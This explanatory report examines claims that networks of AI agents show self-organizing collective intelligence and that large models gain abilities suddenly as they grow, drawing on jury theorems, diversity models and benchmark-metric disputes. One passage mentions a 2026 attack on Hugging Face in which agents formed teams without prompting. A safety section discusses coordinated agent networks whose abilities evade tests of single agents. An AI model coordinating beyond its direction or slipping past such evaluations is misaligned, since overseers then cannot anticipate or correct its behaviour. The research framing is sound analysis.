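# Self-organizing collective intelligence in AI systems and claims about emergent abilities in large models

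## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Self-organizing collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could alone, with the members organizing the work themselves. Biologists study it in ants, bees and termites. AI researchers and journalists now also attribute it to networks of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide on and carry out actions. This claim often appears alongside a different one, that a single AI model gains new abilities suddenly and unpredictably as its developers make it larger. Both are called "emergence", so it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

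*Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (Understanding AI, 2026) recounts a recent example of the group claim. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

The standard example of an emergent ability in large models is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts the results for versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The version with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

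The addition result doesn't involve interacting agents, and the Navier–Stokes announcement doesn't compare models of different sizes, so either claim could be sound even if the other were false.

### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then usually trained further to follow instructions. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can take a sequence of actions, such as opening a file, running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the harness as executing the tools, assembling the text that the model reads and ending the run.

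A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Ten agents that attempt the same problem without contact do not form one. In a multi-agent system, the harness also determines when each agent acts and what information it receives.

Self-organization is order that arises from interaction among the members, with no outside or preassigned organizer. A harness that appoints one leader and several workers already supplies much of that order. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a harness that imposes such a hierarchy, and it leaves to future work how a society of thousands of agents would settle who assigns roles or when to reorganize. Since every harness fixes something, "self-organizing" is probably best read as a matter of degree.

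Collective intelligence is a group's capacity to do better than its members could alone. It is separate from self-organization, and the full claim about groups requires both. A crowd can organize itself without becoming more capable. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 1,000 simulated agents, with no leader, settled on one of two meaningless options. There was no right answer, and Giordano De Marzo, one of the researchers, said that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Conversely, a team under a fixed hierarchy may outperform all its members without having organized itself.

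### Three meanings of "emergence"

In complexity science, an emergent property is one that a whole has but its parts lack, and that arises from the parts' interaction. Krakauer and colleagues concede that no single definition is generally accepted, but they hold that any claim of emergence needs at least a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behavior. In their main example, water, a molecular description has to track the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt. They add that emergent order can come "for free", meaning that nobody designed, trained or selected for it. Quartz crystals, for example, turn pressure into voltage because of how their atoms bond.

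Research on LLMs mostly uses "emergent" in a different sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition compares models and doesn't mention parts or interactions between them. A neural network does have interacting parts, and a new ability might come from some reorganization among them, but a test score cannot establish that. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network.

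The loosest meaning of "emergent" is behavior that surprised a model's developers, which depends on what they knew. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) sorts the ways LLM papers use "emergent properties". One common use covers whatever a model does without explicit training for it. Rogers and Luccioni point out that, on one reading, this includes things the model learned from data its developers were unaware of. LLM training would then be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

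A television report shows how easily people confuse different meanings of "emergence". On April 16, 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with James Manyika, a Google executive, who described his surprise that after a little prompting in Bengali, one of the company's systems "can now translate all of Bengali", as Quartz reported. The programme went further and said that the system had never trained on the language. A post promoting the segment, which Futurism reproduced, then called this mysterious behavior "emergent properties", applying a scientific term to a skill that had supposedly appeared without training.

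Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's own paper on PaLM, its large model at the time. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. Rogers and Luccioni put PaLM's training text at 780 billion tokens, so even this small share would be about 200 million tokens of Bengali, if the percentage counts tokens. Google would have had to show smaller models failing at the same task to claim an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues. A claim of emergence in the complexity-science sense would have required finding a new organization inside the network.

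### Where the ideas come from

The complexity-science meaning of emergence takes its slogan from the title of Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His examples involve symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that flips inside out about 30 billion times a second, so in its stationary state the asymmetry cancels out, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but is heavier, and nobody has observed it flip at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip. Larger molecules can therefore be asymmetrical even though the laws governing them are symmetrical. Physicists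 took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the necessary laws, because they still lacked a concept at the higher level.

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to Anderson's essay, from which they take the idea that quantitative change in a system can produce qualitative change in behavior. This reading is fair to Anderson, who ends by citing Marx to much the same effect. But it omits the need for new concepts and a new description at each level, which Krakauer and colleagues consider essential, and leaves only a change in size and a change in performance.

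The best-known account of intelligence as a society is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He described a mind as many small processes, called agents, that each do something that "needs no mind or thought at all" (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). In 1989 Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in work on robotic systems, and it came to cover any population of simple units that follow local rules and produce ordered group behavior without central control. Craig Reynolds had already simulated a flock of birds this way in 1986, with three rules: each bird avoids crowding its neighbors, steers in their average direction and moves toward their average position. Termites are a striking example from nature. Ananthaswamy reports that these insects, only a few millimetres long, build nests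 6 or 7 metres high.

People now use "agent" and "swarm" for groups of LLMs, but the analogy is imperfect because an LLM agent can write software and prove theorems by itself. A termite cannot design a nest, and one of Minsky's agents cannot think, so when a colony builds a nest or a society of agents thinks, interaction must be the explanation. When a thousand LLM agents do something impressive, their individual ability is an obvious alternative explanation. So is their training text, which presumably includes many accounts of how people divide up work.

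### Four questions to ask of any report

1. Did the group beat an equal-budget baseline?
2. Did interaction matter, or only numbers?
3. Did people prompt, train or steer the behavior?
4. Does a sudden jump survive a change of metric?

An equal-budget baseline is a single agent, or a set of agents that do not interact, given the same computation as the group. Teams usually cost several times as much as one agent, and extra computation tends to improve results however it is used. *AgentRadio* (2026) makes this comparison cleanly. Its team of four agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 62.1% of a set of long tasks at $19.45 per task, about six times the cost of a single agent. Keeping the best of six independent runs cost nearly as much, $17.76 per task, and solved 37.9%. A single agent solved about 32%. The larger budget alone therefore accounts for about 6 points of the team's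 gain, which leaves about 24 points to be explained by coordination.

The same check can also show no clear advantage for a team. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. Both had the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. The team succeeded on 76.9% of tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. All the roles ran on one small model with 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

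Comparisons between groups of agents also depend on which resource, such as time, a study holds equal. Understanding AI reports a test by Anthropic in which 100 agents far outperformed groups of 10 and 30 within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. The larger group's speed is valuable, but it doesn't show that the group could solve more problems. The Navier–Stokes announcement doesn't settle whether larger groups can do so. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, since the company had not paid for a run with fewer. He gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit and the underlying model the rest.

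Using more agents can help even if they never interact. More attempts mean more chances that one is right, and a vote cancels mistakes that agents make independently, though not correlated errors, which they tend to make together. Copies of one model are likely to share many such errors. Researchers also distinguish redundancy, which is information about an outcome that several agents each carry, from synergy, which is information they carry only jointly, and only synergy suggests that the group is more than the sum of its parts.

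One demanding test comes from Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. They had three different models answer each problem alone and then imagined a perfect chooser that picks a correct answer whenever any of the three has one. If a team beats that chooser, some of its correct answers must have come from somewhere other than picking among the members' solo answers. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks the results were as follows:

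| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with about the team's computation | 58.7% |
| Perfect chooser among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team | 66.7% |

In one case, all three models began with wrong answers. One had the key idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the result. Comparing the team with the chooser does not replace a comparison at equal budget, because the team runs up to ten different strategies on each problem and so gets more tries. Both comparisons are needed, and here the team passes both.

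Interaction between agents and the number of agents can also each improve performance. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares many lone agents, one big team and several separate teams as ways to use a compute budget, and finds that the separate teams perform best. The evidence is 10 or 11 team runs per task, and the method needs a reliable way to tell which team did best.

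The label "self-organizing" needs the most care when it comes to people's influence. In the study by Pappu and colleagues, one of the models devised the teamwork strategies by trial and error on 15 mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers then froze ten of these strategies. Each one fixes who takes part in which phase and in what role, so when a team starts a new problem, its members decide only how to divide the reasoning. The agents in OpenAI's swarms appear freer, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they formed teams without being prompted to. Yet Brown has explained that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together. This training weakens the case that the coordination arose without people's influence, although it doesn't make the coordination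 less real or less risky.

A metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a score, and some rules make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a small model gets each digit of a four-digit sum right 60% of the time and a larger one 90%. If the errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, the score rises from 13% to 66%, though per-digit accuracy grew by half. Testing only a few model sizes can have the same effect. Rogers and Luccioni expect that many curves would look smooth if developers also trained models between the usual sizes.

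A jump that remains after both checks would be a real discontinuity in performance, but that would not make it emergence in the complexity-science sense. A computer program that fails until someone adds the last loop also improves all at once, and Krakauer and colleagues do not consider that emergent.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies in this field differ as much in their methods as in their results, and several of the methods can provide evidence about only one of the two claims.

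| Kind of evidence | Groups that organize themselves and outperform their members | Sudden new abilities in single models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Gives conditions under which a group could do better; cannot show that a real group meets them | Can explain how steady improvement might produce a jump in scores |
| Benchmark measurement | Strong on performance if the baseline has an equal budget; says little about who organized the group | The main evidence, if it covers many model sizes and more than one metric |
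| Controlled experiment | Can isolate interaction by cutting communication, or steering by changing the prompts | Can separate the effects of size, training data and prompt |
| Observation of running systems | Shows what agents do over time in an open setting; usually lacks a baseline, and human steering is hard to rule out | Almost none |
| Investigated incident | Can show that unplanned coordination occurred once; cannot give its frequency or compare it with an equal budget | None |

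## Theoretical arguments that a group can outperform its members

Several mathematical results give conditions under which a group does better than its members. The oldest concerns voting, which requires no teamwork. Later ones concern problem solvers who improve one another's work. Recent writing about AI goes much further, arguing from human history and economics that a network of agents could become generally intelligent before any single agent does.

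### Majority voting

The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The members are also independent, so learning that one is right doesn't make another more likely to be right. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

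Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For *n* members, the same calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over every k greater than n/2

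Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right. The sum is about 75% for 11 members and 98% for 101.

Adding two voters to a group of odd size can change the result only if a single vote decided it. The new voters correct a wrong result if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each member is right with probability *p*, a correction is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as an overturning. For members who are right 60% of the time, it is 1.5 times as likely, so adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be right. As the group grows without limit, the share of correct votes approaches *p* (the law of large numbers), so the majority will be right if *p* is above one half.

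By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 members is right only about 2% of the time. A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member when members differ in accuracy. If someone who is right 80% of the time votes with two people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time.

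### Correlated errors

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 101 members vote independently on half of all questions and all copy one member's answer on the other half. Each member is still right 60% of the time. The group is right 98% of the time when its members vote independently but only 60% when they copy, which averages to 79%. Adding members would hardly help, because the average cannot exceed 80%.

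Members can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Suppose the evidence is good on 70% of questions, where each member is right 75% of the time, and misleading on the other 30%, where each is right 25% of the time. The average member is again right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 members is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so the group is right about 70% of the time overall, but does worse than a single member on the misleading questions.

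| Members | Independent | All copy one answer on half the questions | Evidence misleads on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem for situations where the evidence can be misleading. Under their premises, large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. This theorem seems the more useful one for AI.

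Voting is less effective at correcting errors among copies of one model, because they have the same parameters and so share whatever gaps and mistaken beliefs training left. Given the same question, they differ only through random token sampling and whatever each copy has read or tried since it started. A vote among many copies therefore converges on the answer the model gives most often. Voting removes occasional slips when that answer is correct, but when it is wrong, adding copies makes the group more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes because it only needs to be the most common, but adding votes won't help if the model rarely gives it.

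Mixing different models should help to the extent that they fail on different questions. Developers train many models on much the same public text, so models from different companies may be less independent than they look. Only tests of voting among LLMs can show how much of the gain predicted by Condorcet's jury theorem they achieve in practice.

### Diverse problem solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups whose members improve on one another's solutions, rather than voting among answers they already have. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they reported that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent and approach a problem. A University of Michigan press release on the work, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving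 tasks*, distinguishes this from differences of race, gender or age.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows the mechanism with a small example. There are three solvers and four possible solutions, of which *d* is the best. Each solver takes a solution and either improves it or leaves it unchanged.

| Current solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
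|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best on average, with a mean final value of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But when it starts from *a*, it stops at *b*, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solver 2 can move from *b* to *c*, and Solver 1 can then move from *c* to *d*. The pair always finds the best solution because its members get stuck in different places.

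Hong and Page's theorem generalizes this. Its assumptions, including one that critics showed it needs, are these:

- All solvers rank the solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have equal value.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by working on its own result a second time.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point, and one solver has a higher average than all the rest.
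- Whenever the current solution is not the best one, at least one solver can change it.
- Solvers work one after another until all are stuck, and there is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each.

Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms, with probability one, a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a larger random pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She illustrated the proof with six solvers, picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and a group containing every solver always finds the best solution. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, and together they perform exactly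 like one copy. The theorem therefore compares a group of all the solvers with one solver who, by assumption, does not always find the best solution. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had not ruled out solutions of equal value.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, and the replies to Thompson are stronger here. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation. Solvers search a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 1 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher point. Nine random solvers working in relay reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine solvers that did best individually. The random group did better on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes.

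Thompson had attributed such wins to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She found that teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than a typical random team. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but thought her discussion of randomization valuable. Grim and colleagues then tested her explanation by building teams, without randomness, whose step lengths together covered as many of the available numbers as possible. These teams clearly beat the random ones, so coverage of different methods explains the result better than randomness does.

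The advantage of diversity turned out to depend on the problem. On Hong and Page's landscapes, neighboring points have unrelated heights, so a solver who excels on one landscape is lucky and has no skill that carries over to the next. Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes so that neighboring points had similar heights. Skill then carried over, and beyond a moderate smoothness teams of the best performers beat random teams, though by small margins (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). When solvers could draw on a larger range of step lengths, random teams won again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that models of this type give no reliable evidence of when.

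Thompson is right about the theorem, and Hong and Page are right that the simulated effect exists.

 What survives is the lesson of the small example: an extra member is valuable if it can make progress where the others are stuck.

LLM agents only partly fit the assumptions. An agent can replace a correct solution with a wrong one, so the assumption that agents never make a solution worse requires a dependable check, such as a program that verifies proofs. Identical copies are also more useful than the theorem allows. Romaniega imagines creating 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, they would achieve no more than one Tao, whereas real copies would divide the work. Applying Condorcet's theorem to copies would instead overstate their value, because it counts each one as an independent voter.

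### Building on a shared record

The solvers in these models pass their work from one to the next in an orderly sequence, whereas termites coordinate without one. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" for how termites coordinate: the trace of one insect's work prompts the next insect's work. Ants searching for food coordinate in a similar way, using scent. Those on the shorter of two routes return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants, while the scent on neglected routes evaporates. The colony therefore finds the shorter route without any ant comparing the two.

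A shared file, code repository or task list can do the same for AI agents. One agent records that an approach failed or saves a proof of an intermediate step, and another agent that starts hours later reads this and continues from there. The group keeps its members' findings even though it has no leader and no member remembers everything.

*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) uses simulations and experiments to compare two ways for a group to solve a problem. In a chain, each person continued from a predecessor's solution. In an independent group, people worked separately and the best solution counted. Which method did better depended on the individuals' skill and the complexity of the problem.

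One difficulty is communication. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 10,000 agents form almost 50 million, too many for every agent to talk to every other. With a shared record, each agent needs only one connection, but if every agent reads all the others' notes, the total reading still grows with the square of the group's size. Ants avoid this problem because each ant senses only the scent where it stands.

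Agents may also duplicate work. If 100 agents each choose at random among 100 tasks, they will cover about 63 of them on average. They can reduce this duplication by marking tasks as taken, provided that the marks appear before others choose. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents that share task queues, code and limited computation normally get in one another's way when they take the same action. They therefore benefit from adopting different roles.

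The most serious limit is probably the spread of errors. A false entry misleads everyone who relies on it, so solvers who were independent now share errors, like the copying voters in the table above. Even accurate entries can do harm if they lead everyone to the same solution. In simulations from *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), groups whose members always adopted the best known solution could do worse than groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites several studies in which groups with fewer connections did better on complex tasks. The usual explanation is that slower communication gives a promising but unfinished idea time to develop before the group abandons it.

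### A general intelligence of groups?

All these results concern one kind of task at a time. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether some human groups are better at tasks in general, as some individuals are. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor captured much of this pattern. The factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was higher in groups whose members read other people's emotions well and shared speaking turns more equally.

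Other psychologists dispute both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the data in 2017 and argued that they don't support a general factor. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new experiments in which the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others responded in 2021 by analyzing 22 studies covering more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

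Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their factor compares groups with other groups. A group could score higher than most others on every task and still do worse than its best member alone, so the factor is poor evidence that groups outperform their members. It is also unclear whether turn-taking or reading faces would matter for agents that exchange text.

### From human societies to networks of agents

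Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. They reject the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it surpasses humanity. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than anyone could oversee. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the economy, but the system he served was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

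Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. LLMs learn from the written output of human social life, and they believe that even a single model reasons better when it simulates a debate among several perspectives. Agents can also copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and recombine the results, and each copy can do the same in turn. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together. They think developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury, as into the agents themselves.

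This is plausible as history but weak as a forecast, because a handful of past transitions can't establish that the next one will have the same cause. Humans gain from society partly because each person learns slowly, knows little and dies. An LLM begins with much of what society has written down, and its copies all begin with the same knowledge, so they may have less to gain from one another. Evans and colleagues cite Woolley's study to support the claim that intelligence has always involved interaction between distinct perspectives, but they don't mention that the study is disputed.

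Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. They define AGI as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. In their example of producing a financial report, one agent coordinates, another finds company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs the analysis in code. They think economic incentives favor this path, because a specialized agent is often good enough and cheaper than the most powerful model. Common communication standards would let agents find and hire one another. The transition could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better system for distributing tasks, and it might not need a central coordinator.

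The group in the financial report example can do something that none of its members can, but only because each member has different tools. One agent with all the tools might write the report alone. The case for a patchwork also depends on single agents remaining limited, which has become less certain. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take people under 3 hours. In May 2026 the evaluation organization METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If single agents keep improving this quickly, one could become general before any patchwork does.

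Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But the same similarity also leads copies to make the same mistakes, so a network of them might coordinate very well while acting on a shared error.

Their safety concern applies even if the forecast is wrong. If coordination can produce abilities that individual agents lack, tests of individual agents will miss them. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* derives a similar concern from its model, in which an operator can set off system-wide coordination by improving only the routing and communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks across many fields that no member can solve alone.

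### Holme's objections and the open premises

The network scientist Petter Holme answered Evans in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and cites the diminishing returns on investment in science as one sign of this. He suggests that collective intelligence may once have outweighed collective stupidity, giving humanity the knowledge that later went into AI, but that the two may now be in balance. In that case, adding members would not get people or agents much further.

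Holme offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have measured it. Condorcet's theorem gives him some support, since voting makes a fairly unreliable group almost always wrong, just as it makes a fairly reliable one almost always right. In research on human groups, *The more the merrier?* similarly reports that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. It cites earlier work on free-riding, groupthink and the increasing effort needed to coordinate.

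He also distrusts analogies with human society, though he admits he has just used one, because AI agents need not resemble people and commercial pressure may make them resemble people less. He warns that those who promise breakthroughs have vested interests. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all list a Google research team among their affiliations, and Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind. These ties are a good reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

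Holme wants researchers to find out which account is true before going further, and they can do much of this because the disputed premises are mostly empirical. Condorcet's conclusion follows from his assumptions, and researchers can check those assumptions by giving many agents the same test and measuring how often they are right and how often they are wrong on the same questions. They can check whether agents recognize a better solution by showing them pairs of solutions of known quality. They can also plant a false entry in a shared record to see how far errors spread. Testing the patchwork hypothesis requires comparing a network with a single agent that has the same tools and budget. The claim that all intelligence is social is harder to test, because Evans and colleagues define intelligence as relational and hold that the explosion is, in a sense, "already here".

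## Benchmark scores and the dispute over sudden abilities

The claim that single models gain abilities suddenly rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the scores, including whether abilities really appear suddenly and whether anyone can predict when one will appear.

### The curves of 2022

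Wei and colleagues collected other teams' published results and plotted them against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Their main plots cover five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models in a family differ in size but share most of their design and training method. The tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. They called an ability emergent if a family's scores stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

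One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. GPT-3's scores stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise sharply at 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). LaMDA's scores rise only at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. In three model families, the smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better.

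| Family | Largest model still guessing on MMLU | Next model up, well above guessing | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

With no model sizes in between, these plots cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb.

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is better evidence that a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance, and suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

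Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because its training data were better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note that Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

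Wei and colleagues also found no clear pattern in which tasks show sudden jumps in scores. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, according to whether scores rose smoothly, jumped or stayed at chance level. Jumps were relatively uncommon among arithmetic and mathematics tasks, although some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* and *α*, then:

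loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where α is negative

P(one token right) = e^(−loss(N))

P(all L tokens right) ≈ P(one token right)^L

The last line assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but find that the result still resembles the published curves.

The distortion already seen with four-digit sums is greater for longer answers, such as one of ten tokens:

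| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on a ten-token answer, the average number of mistakes falls from five to one, but the share of perfect answers grows more than 350-fold.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100 questions, so it looks incapable.

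Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, even when the answer is only one token long. The model earns the point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If the other three options are equally likely, the model scores zero whether it gives the correct option 10% or 24%, but earns the full point at 26%. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend the Brier score instead, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so it also reflects gains below the threshold.

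### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the outputs fixed and changed only how they scored them. When they counted perfect answers, scores on the four-digit sums showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got some sums exactly right, at a rate above chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

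This is strong evidence that the metric affects the shape of the arithmetic curve. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, because only four model sizes were publicly available and none had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities could not be queried. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, only 4 showed any of the jumps that Wei had labeled by hand. Exact match with the right answer and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of those jumps. If those two are also the most common metrics, they would account for a large share of the jumps whatever the cause, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that the choice of metric produces them. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose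 outputs were available. On tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search, some may show a jump by chance. It lists about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, which multiply to 88,000 combinations, though it gives the total as about a million.

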